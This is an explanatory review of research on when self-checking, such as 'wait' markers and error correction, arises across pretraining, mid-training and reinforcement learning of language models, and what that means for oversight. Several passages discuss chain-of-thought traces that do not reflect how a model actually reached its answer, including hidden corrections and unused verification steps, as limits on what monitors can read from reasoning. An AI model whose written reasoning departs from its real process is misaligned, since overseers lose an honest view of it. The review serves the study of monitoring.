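# When Self-Checking Appears in the Training of Language Models, and What That Means for Oversight

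## What counts as self-checking, and what it means for it to appear

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train many of these models to write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In this working, a model often goes back over what it has written. For example, it may recompute a product, reread the question, or drop one approach and try another. Researchers call such passages self-checking, self-verification or reflection, more or less interchangeably. They disagree about where the behaviour comes from. Some trace it to reinforcement learning, late in training, while others find it in models that have so far only learned to predict text. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from researchers using the same name for different things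 they measure.

### One correction, four parts

Take an invented example. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 39 pencils. How many remain? A model writes:

> 17 × 24 = 398. Wait, let me check that. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408, so 398 was wrong. 408 − 39 = 369 pencils remain.

"Wait" is a reflection marker, a word that often introduces a self-check. The check itself is the second multiplication, which uses a different method. The words "so 398 was wrong" record that an error was detected. The improved answer is 369, instead of the 359 that the uncorrected working would have given. All four appear together in this example, but in experiments some often appear without the others, so one is not reliable evidence for the rest.

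The marker "wait" sometimes appears when there is nothing to correct. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" followed within two sentences. In one model at the end of its reinforcement learning, the word followed 73.7% of the faulty openings and 25.4% of the correct ones, so it was more common after an error.

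Models can also check their work without using a marker. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, set the probability of "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words to zero while a model was writing. On grade-school word problems, almost all of the larger model's reflective responses remained reflective. In one of them, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its answer. One weakness of this result is that another language model judged which responses were reflective. Kou and colleagues tried two such judges, and one of them reversed the trend that human labellers saw. Markers can still help to start a check, even though they aren't necessary for one. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disturbed models' reasoning partway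 through, let them continue, and found that short expressions of doubt played a central part in recovery.

A check need not change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a candidate answer. More than 90% of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures are weaker evidence against the checks than they seem, since a check on a right answer should confirm it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more awkward result. Its experiments altered numbers earlier in a trace, left a correct self-verification step in place, and asked for the answer. Sometimes the model used the step and recovered, but other times it left the step unused and answered wrongly.

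Detection without correction is harder to define, because it depends on who does the detecting. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a trace was correct. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Four attempts to use the internal signal to repair the errors failed. A researcher can therefore read the information from the activations, but this is a weaker claim than saying the model has noticed its mistake.

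*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave models their own wrong solutions to word problems and asked whether they were correct. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% as wrong and fixed 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. These are old models, and Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% on detection. Haiku's results are harder to dismiss because it fixed more errors than it flagged. Li suggests it may have solved the problems afresh without recognising its errors.

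A model can also give the right answer without writing any correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models of the DeepSeek-R1 family received grade-school problems with an error planted in the reasoning trace. In 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in the trace. They explicitly corrected it in under 6% of cases. The paper calls this hidden self-correction, but acknowledges that the models may instead have ignored the trace and solved the problem again when writing the final answer.

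The distinction is older than reasoning models. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separated recoveries from error by whether the model's text mentions the error. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, makes the same distinction between explicit and implicit reflection, but it counts every right answer that follows a misleading trace as one or the other. This definition settles a question the DeepSeek-R1 experiment leaves open, and it makes implicit reflection easy to find.

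### The stages of training, and how to look inside them

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data, often including worked reasoning, and produces the base model. Kou and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers released every stage, on a set of competition-style problems called MATH-500. It scored 0.1% after pretraining, 35.7% after mid-training and 51.2% as the finished base model. The low score after pretraining makes early self-checking hard to study in mathematics, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand can hardly be expected to correct its errors.

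Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers, and if those examples are reasoning traces full of "wait" and "let me check", it learns to imitate those phrases too. Some developers then tune the model towards preferred answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples its own solutions, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The reward does not directly depend on whether a solution contains self-checks, but they can still become more common, either because they help the model reach correct answers or because they tend to appear alongside something else that does.

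In zero-RL, developers skip the fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model with the much-quoted "aha moment", was trained this way. Zero-RL is a clean test of whether reinforcement learning can produce self-checking by itself only if the base model was not already trained on reasoning traces, and it may have been during mid-training. Answers can also improve in zero-RL with the marker almost absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 (the starting score is low partly because of the prompt format), yet Kou and colleagues found the word "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million sampled tokens.

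To find out when something arises, researchers run the same test on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying finished models to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and studying models during training to embryology. The method depends on which checkpoints the developers kept. Pythia, a suite of small models built for such research, has checkpoints at the start, at every power of two up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. If a change happens between two checkpoints, researchers can't tell from them whether it was gradual or sudden.

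A checkpoint series also usually comes from a single training run, so it cannot show how much the date would change if the developers trained again from a different random start. When the training data change between stages, comparing checkpoints can identify the stage in which a behaviour appeared, but not the examples that produced it.

### Four answers to "when did it appear?"

Even when the checkpoints are available and the test is fixed, the date of the first occurrence depends on how thoroughly one searches. Kou and colleagues found "wait" once in 434,190 tokens sampled from the base model Qwen3-4B. The word was present by the standard of first occurrence but absent by theirs, which requires at least 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. After training with a reinforcement-learning recipe called General-Reasoner, the same model used it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times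 as often. Whether reinforcement learning introduced the word or amplified it depends on which standard one uses. Kou and colleagues treat the case as the one exception among 18 runs to their finding that zero-RL does not produce the marker, and they suspect that the word was latent in the base model.

Self-checking can also be dated from the point at which a suitable prompt reliably elicits it. Essential AI's experiments take this approach. When the researchers added "Wait," to a faulty solution, a small OLMo-2 model pretrained on only 38 billion tokens continued by writing that 42.6 is not a whole number.

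Elicitation can reveal self-checking long before a model does it spontaneously. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) took failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points and let the models continue. The models almost never recovered on their own when the cut came near the end. They recovered markedly more often after an inserted expression of doubt, along the lines of "Hmm, I'm not sure", even though it gave no hint of what was wrong. Someone reading only ordinary outputs would have concluded that these models could not correct themselves. For someone monitoring a deployed model, the most important date is probably when spontaneous self-checking becomes frequent, which may be in a later stage of training than the date an elicitation test gives.

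The last candidate is the date from which self-checking improves results, which depends on which cases are counted. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that self-correction is associated with only a modest gain in accuracy across all traces, but with a recovery rate 39 percentage points higher among traces that already contain a detected failure. These are only associations, and models may simply correct themselves more often when the failure is easier. The candidate dates can also differ within a single family of checkpoints. On a task that asks for the input of a short program given its output, Essential AI found that OLMo-2 models pointed out their own errors well before they could fix them.

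### How a score can turn a slope into a cliff

How a behaviour is scored, a choice made before anyone looks at the model, can determine whether it seems to arise gradually or abruptly. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
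|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 increases the share of solved problems by about a third of a percentage point, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the share by 15 points, from 67% to 82%. A model whose per-step accuracy rises steadily will therefore seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

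*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports what looks like a real case of an ability appearing suddenly. Across 19 models, scores on a Korean reasoning benchmark stayed near zero until training compute reached a certain level, then rose sharply. Yet a simple regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. In one part of the benchmark, that last step was plain division, which is not a skill limited to large models. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

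The same distortion can affect measurements of self-correction in two ways. First, a planted-error test that looks only at the final answer requires the model to notice the error, repair it and finish the remaining steps. If each of these succeeds half the time, the model passes 12.5% of the tests; at 70% each, it passes 34%. Second, a small gain in checking can produce a large gain in solved problems. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.95 learns to catch and fix two in five of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 0.97, and its success rate on the 20-step problem rises from 36% to 54%. These figures assume that steps succeed or fail independently, which is least likely to hold for self-checking because a later step can undo an earlier mistake.

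Thresholds have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a benchmark that reports only the probability that a continuous score exceeds a cut-off. The score may rise steadily with model scale while the reported probability stays near zero, then climbs steeply as the score passes the cut-off. Always choosing a model's most probable next token, a common practice, imposes a similar threshold. If the two most probable tokens are "So" at 0.31 and "Wait" at 0.30, the output will always contain "So", but a small shift in those probabilities would make it always contain "Wait" instead.

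*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking inside the model for measures that change before the visible jump.

### The emergent-abilities debate

These points come largely from an argument about model scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues already warned that all-or-nothing scoring may make gradual gains look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on classification tasks,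 which don't require getting a long answer entirely right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the warning their central claim in the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they added test problems, they found that the small models scored above chance; a test with 100 items is too small to reliably detect an ability that succeeds once in a thousand tries. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large benchmark appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing, which partly answers the point about classification tasks.

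*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, including the probability the model gives to the correct option. Performance still turned upward when the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argued that performance may jump in a single training run, while the probability that a run acquires the skill changes smoothly with scale, so the average over many models changes gradually.

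In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities emerge during training rather than at what scale, and timing during training is what matters for self-checking. They tracked how Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starts, performed on small tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at different times for different starts. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint, it gained most of the ability.

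This is good evidence that some jumps are real. But it concerns very simple skills, which Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested on one prompt at a time. Noticing that 398 is wrong takes several skills. If each appears abruptly but at a different time, the combined ability could still seem to improve gradually. Calling a change abrupt also requires a criterion, which researchers in child development have tried to state formally.

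*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism. None of the experiments in this debate measured self-checking.

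## Planted-error tests on pretraining checkpoints

Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025) is the most direct attempt to find self-checking before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report on R1 had described reflection as emerging from a model's interaction with the reinforcement-learning environment. The Essential AI study tested that account by giving partly trained models a wrong solution and recording whether they recovered from it. It used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, all from the first stage of pretraining, before any mid-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The checkpoints came in three sizes: 19 had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), 10 had 13 billion and 11 had 32 billion.

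### Building the wrong solutions

A pretraining checkpoint can only continue a text, so each test item consists of a question, a wrong solution and the word "Wait,", which the researchers call the trigger. The model then writes whatever comes next. The test is called situational reflection if the wrong solution came from another source and self-reflection if the checkpoint wrote it.

To test situational reflection in mathematics, the researchers started with correct solutions to GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and to GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of it. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each solution as a short Python program, introduced an error and turned the program back into prose. The errors were of seven kinds, including changing the starting quantity, altering an operation, adding a needless step and omitting a necessary one. Applying all seven to the 1,209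 Platinum questions gave 8,463 solutions. The researchers discarded 240 that still reached the original answer, which left 8,223.

The other tasks needed different methods. CruxEval asks for the output of a short Python function given its input, or the input given its output. GPT-4o wrote misleading explanations for both versions. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3's own failed solutions and had the model invent bad arguments for the questions it answered correctly. TriviaQA tests general knowledge and has no reasoning to corrupt, so the misleading text was a passage similar to the proper source but without the answer, followed by the answer to a different question.

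To build the self-reflection sets, the researchers ran the checkpoints on the original questions and collected their failures. They kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, so that they could compare the checkpoints fairly on the same set. This left few questions, all of them hard. The two mathematics sets hold between 50 and 140 questions, depending on model size, and the TriviaQA sets hold between 41 and 83.

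Four metrics describe the responses. Accuracy is the share of items with a right final answer. The explicit reflection rate is the share in which the model acknowledges an error. Explicit reflection accuracy counts responses that acknowledge an error and reach the right answer, and implicit reflection accuracy counts right answers with no acknowledgement. DeepSeek-V3 classified the responses by whether they acknowledged an error. Compared with human labels on 360 responses, 95% to 100% of the acknowledgements it marked were correct, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the actual ones. Some of the right answers in the implicit category therefore belong in the explicit one.

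One printed response shows the behaviour at its best. In the problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted solution correctly gives $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but then gives the total as $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on 353 billion tokens continued the solution, writing that 80 was not the answer, that it had forgotten the mechanic's cost, and that the total was $230.

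### What the checkpoints did

The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 pairings of six datasets with 40 checkpoints. The nine exceptions all come from the CruxEval task of predicting an input. On each of the other five tasks, even the earliest checkpoint recovered at least once. It had been trained on 38 billion tokens, about 1% of the total for the last checkpoint tested at that model size. Because recovery on those tasks was already present at the first measurement, the study cannot show when it began. The starting point is even less clear for the larger models, whose earliest checkpoints had been trained on 860 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) and 546 billion tokens (32 billion parameters).

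"At least one" is also a very easy standard to meet. A checkpoint that reached the right answer by chance once in a thousand tries would almost certainly meet it on 8,223 items. Guessing alone would also be enough on the seven BIG-Bench Hard puzzles that offer only two options.

The correlations are more informative. The researchers correlated each metric with the logarithm of pretraining compute, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

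| Task | Planted errors: right answers | Planted errors: acknowledged | Own errors: right answers | Own errors: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, predict input | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predict output | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

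The first column averages 0.76, the figure in the paper's summary. On the mathematics problems, nearly all of the growth came from responses that acknowledged the error, while implicit recoveries had about zero correlation with compute. On TriviaQA, implicit recoveries did grow with compute (a correlation of 0.62), probably because a model that knows more facts can simply give the right one.

These correlations don't separate the effect of longer training from that of larger model size. The 13 checkpoints with the least compute all have 7 billion parameters, and the seven with the most all have 32 billion. Part of the 0.76 correlation could therefore reflect the difference between small and large models, which doesn't show when a behaviour arises within one training run. The study's additional test on Qwen2.5 has the same limitation, since it compared finished base models of six sizes.

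Self-reflection was much weaker. The checkpoints corrected at least one of their own errors in 154 of the 240 pairs. The paper describes this as about 64.2% of "task attempts", but it is a share of pairs, and the paper itself calls self-reflection rare. The average correlation between compute and right answers fell to 0.36, while the average correlation between compute and acknowledged errors stayed at 0.72. With more pretraining, the models acknowledged more often that their own answer was wrong, but improved much less at correcting it.

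### With and without the trigger

Every item ends in "Wait,", so the models never had to produce this trigger themselves. To test its effect, Essential AI compared it on GSM8K-Platinum with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The models recovered more often as pretraining went on, even without a trigger. Accuracy was highest with "Wait, I made a mistake", lower with "Wait,", and lowest with no trigger.

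The researchers found that they could reproduce the accuracy with "Wait," from the other two results. When "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, its accuracy was about the same as after "I made a mistake". When it didn't, accuracy was about the same as with no trigger. Accuracy with "Wait," is therefore e × b + (1 − e) × a, where e is the explicit reflection rate, b is the accuracy after "I made a mistake", and a is the implicit accuracy with no trigger. With invented figures of 60% for b, 20% for a and one half for e, the result is 40%. As pretraining continues, e rises, and the models more often treat "Wait," as the start of a correction.

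The paper concludes that explicit reflection causes the higher accuracy. The experiment shows that the trigger raises accuracy, because the researchers changed only the trigger. It is weaker evidence that acknowledging an error raises accuracy, since a model may acknowledge errors mainly on the items where they are easiest to spot and repair.

Finished models respond to a trigger too. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that appending "Wait" to models' own wrong outputs led them to correct errors they had previously left uncorrected; "But" and "However" worked less well. It also found that popular fine-tuning datasets without reasoning traces contain almost no correction markers, which may be why the models rarely start a correction themselves. OLMo-2 rarely does so either, and Kou and colleagues counted only 0.16 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens in its 7-billion-parameter base model,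 compared with about five in OLMo-3's, which learned to use the word during mid-training.

But "Wait," also makes models revise correct steps. When Kou and colleagues inserted it after correct steps, OLMo-3's base model revised the step in 11.7% of continuations, compared with 5.0% after the neutral word "Next,". A language model judged what counted as a revision, so the exact rates are uncertain. The revisions almost never replaced a correct value with a wrong one. Still, "Wait," works partly as a request to revise, and revising is always right in Essential AI's test because every solution there is wrong.

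Planted-error tests can also miss an ability that a checkpoint has. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) perturbed the reasoning of finished models and found that two without reasoning training, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, recovered on MATH-500 about as well as the reasoning model QwQ. QwQ's tendency to question itself depended on the style of the text it had to continue. A checkpoint might therefore question its own reasoning even if it doesn't question text written by DeepSeek-V3.

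### Did the models find the error?

As with the hidden self-corrections of the DeepSeek-R1 models, a right answer in these tests doesn't show that the model noticed the error. In one TriviaQA item, the question is who Sherlock Holmes's housekeeper was, and the planted answer is "Sir Arthur Conan Doyle". The checkpoint replied that it thought the housekeeper was Mrs Hudson, but it might have said the same without the planted answer. Models also get better at answering questions during pretraining, so a model that ignored every planted solution would still score higher at later checkpoints.

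The self-reflection sets contain only questions that every checkpoint of that size had failed, so solving the problem afresh should help less there. The link between compute and correct answers is indeed much weaker on these sets, as one would expect if better problem-solving accounts for much of the situational result. But the comparison is inconclusive, because mistakes on these questions are also harder to correct for a model that has noticed them.

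Explicit acknowledgements are better evidence, although several of the printed ones are less impressive on a close reading:

- In a puzzle about counting vegetables, the planted solution counts three cabbages as one. The checkpoint wrote "I forgot the onion!", which the solution had in fact counted, and raised the total from 10 to 11. The right total is 12.
- In another counting puzzle, the planted solution already contains the words "Wait, I forgot to count the couch". The checkpoint repeated them, added one to the total and got the right answer.
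- One checkpoint objected that 14.67 litres is not a whole number and rounded it up to 15. This happens to be right, but the real mistake was to treat a spilled litre of juice drink as a litre of water.

The last case resembles the remark from the earliest checkpoint that 42.6 is not a whole number. A model can make such an objection from the form of the answer, without checking the working. This is still useful error detection, but it is much simpler than finding a faulty step. Because the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

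A matched error-free control would help with the acknowledgements. For each wrong solution, the researchers would also present the correct one, cut off at the same point and followed by the same trigger. If expressions of doubt became more common after both, the models would have learned a way of continuing "Wait,". If they became more common only after the wrong solutions, the models would have learned to tell the two apart. The paired openings in Kou and colleagues' test are such a control, although they used them only from OLMo-3's finished base model onwards and without a trigger. The base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the faulty openings and after 19.9% of the correct ones. It did distinguish them, but a test with only faulty openings would have credited it with the full 47.1%. (The same pair of rates is the basis for measuring how much a marker can tell a monitor.)

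The control wouldn't show whether a model had solved the problem from scratch. Testing that would also require measuring each checkpoint's accuracy on the question alone, then looking at recoveries on questions that checkpoint can't solve unaided.

An appendix to *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* reports a measurement that uses neither the trigger nor the classifier. The researchers took a wrong solution, attached either the wrong answer it leads to or the right one, and compared the model's perplexity on the two texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On average, it was lower with the wrong answer, but the difference shrank during pretraining and nearly vanished in some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints. Because perplexity is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced this trend. But the difference would also shrink if the model just became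 better at predicting the whole text, since that lowers both perplexities. The difference also never reversed, so even the best checkpoints did not predict the right answer better than the wrong one after a misleading solution.

### Other measurements across pretraining

Later studies have measured abilities that a self-check plausibly draws on, such as telling true statements from false ones or knowing which of one's answers are right. These studies find that pretraining produces these abilities, but they differ on whether the abilities develop gradually.

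The results most like Essential AI's come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which trained probes to read from OLMo-3's activations whether a statement is true. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 after mid-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage. The paper used six first-stage checkpoints for one model and five for the other, so a jump between two checkpoints would be easy to miss. The probes also learned from a million labels, and, as with any probe, the model may not use the information they detect.

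A model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones seems to appear early in pretraining and then change little. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons called adapters that make a checkpoint state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They scored how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (guessing scores 0.5). An adapter trained on OLMo-3 7B at 10% of pretraining scored 0.860 on that checkpoint and 0.870 on the final one. An adapter trained on the final checkpoint scored only slightly higher there, at 0.885. A steady rise in this ability throughout pretraining should have produced a larger gap between the scores at 10% and 100%. The comparison uses a single training seed.

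But much of that score reflects which questions are hard. When Wang and colleagues applied confidence values from earlier checkpoints unchanged to later ones, the copied values still scored 0.839, although they contain no information about the later checkpoints. The researchers therefore built sets of questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. Copied values score exactly 0.5 on these sets, while adapters trained on early checkpoints scored 0.748. The models do have some information about which questions they can answer at a given checkpoint, but the usual score overstates how much.

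*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such calibration from ordinary pretraining. The argument depends on how next-token prediction penalises errors, so it does not extend to reinforcement learning. The paper also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning, which is where written self-checks happen, can break the calibration.

Studies of finished models have had mixed results on whether such abilities improve with scale. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, could often predict from a base model's activations whether its answer would be right, but the predictions were not clearly better for larger models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model gains when it uses its own judgements to select among its answers. The smallest models gained nothing, although they could solve some of the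 problems. With certain methods of judging, the relative gain grew with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Perhaps small models already contain information about whether their answers are right, but only more capable models can use it. This is hard to test with the released models in these studies because they differ in training data as well as size.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) supports Essential AI's finding that models acknowledge errors before they can fix them. It fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that they learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At some points verification was well above chance while production was near zero. A model can therefore recognise a wrong answer without being able to solve the problem from scratch. The training loss fell smoothly and did not reveal the gap. However, the experiment used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and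 the experimenters asked the models to verify the facts.

The onset can also be sudden, at least in a toy model. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a one-layer network was trained on simple statements, 99% of them true. An internal distinction between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, long after the network had memorised the facts. The distinction appeared later when false statements were rarer, and never when there were none. If larger models behave similarly, the timing could depend on how many mistakes the training text contains.

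The main evidence against a smooth rise comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMo-3 checkpoints on questions where the preceding text, or a strong intuition, points to a wrong answer. In one test, the model sees three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer is 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this kind of item after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores swung similarly on questions about surprising truths and common misconceptions, and on puzzles such as the one about a bat and ball that together cost $1.10. The swings persisted with continuous scoring, while results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

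These tests don't involve self-checking, but they resemble planted-error tests in that the preceding text points to the wrong answer. Essential AI's 32-billion-parameter checkpoints are mostly 500 to 800 billion tokens apart, so a collapse that lasted 20 billion tokens would probably fall between two of them or appear as a single odd point. One of the paper's plots does leave out the checkpoint at 1,192 billion tokens as an outlier. A correlation of 0.76 also leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. The paper's claim that self-correction "improves steadily over time" therefore fairly describes the average trend, but individual checkpoints may lie well off it. Detecting sudden swings would require checkpoints a few tens of billions of tokens apart, which the study has only for the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 391 billion tokens.

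## Counts of reflective words through training

Anyone with a model's outputs can count how often it writes "wait" or "check", without planting errors or judging what each passage does. Counts like these from DeepSeek-R1-Zero were the original evidence that self-checking appears during reinforcement learning. Most later counts were made to test or explain what DeepSeek found.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curves

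DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

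The "aha moment" is a passage written by an intermediate version of the model. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, rearranged the result into a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The printed excerpt stops before the answer, so it doesn't show whether the restart helped.

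The counts are in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Three people proposed reflective words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But the model hardly used "wait" early in training and used it only occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, before its use spiked sharply at points after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

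So one training run gave evidence for both a gradual and an abrupt account. The two curves are consistent because "wait" makes up a small part of the total. The axis runs to 14,000 on the plot of all ten words and to 1,400 on the plot of "wait", so even a steep rise in "wait" would barely change the combined curve. The combined curve could also be smooth because several words rose suddenly at different times.

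Both curves are hard to interpret, though. DeepSeek plotted raw counts, as Kou and colleagues point out, and the model's responses grew longer throughout the run. If the average response became five times as long, a model that used the ten words at a constant rate would show a fivefold increase. "But" and "however" are also common in writing that contains no self-checking.

A change in the training set-up may explain the spikes in "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that response length and performance both jumped at that step as a result. The spikes began at about the same time. The model may have found a new way of reasoning, or it may have had more room for a habit it was already acquiring. Telling these apart would require the rate of "wait" per thousand tokens and, ideally, a second run with the limit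 unchanged.

### Reflective phrases before reinforcement learning

Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported aha moments in much smaller models. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the base models these groups used already wrote reflective phrases. They gave each model 500 questions from the MATH problem set and sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens.

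The Qwen2.5 models wrote "recheck", "rethink" and "try again" before any reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Rho-Math wrote "re-evaluate" and "check again", and DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". Llama-3.1-8B wrote none of the phrases. Liu and colleagues suspect the differences come from pretraining data. Qwen2.5 models produced the most reflective phrases, and most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from them. Those projects could therefore find reflection after training that was already present before it. Many of the base models' reflections were superficial, meaning they did not lead to a right answer.

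This study doesn't test DeepSeek's claim about "wait" because the researchers left that word off their list, thinking it might appear without real reflection. They also hadn't yet tested the model that DeepSeek trained to create R1-Zero.

A month later, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt and found what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. They identified it by combining a keyword search with a language model's judgement. In one response, the base model was counting the elements in Pascal's triangle when it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it suggested checking for an error and verifying the conditions of the problem. A third example is less convincing, because the model wrote "Aha!" on finding a trigonometric identity it could use, not on checking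 its earlier work.

These examples show that the base model already used reflective words, which rules out the strongest claim of emergence, that the behaviour was wholly absent before R1-Zero's training. They are compatible with DeepSeek's curve, which starts near zero, since a model can write "wait" occasionally before training and much more often afterwards. They don't show how much of the later increase came from reinforcement learning.

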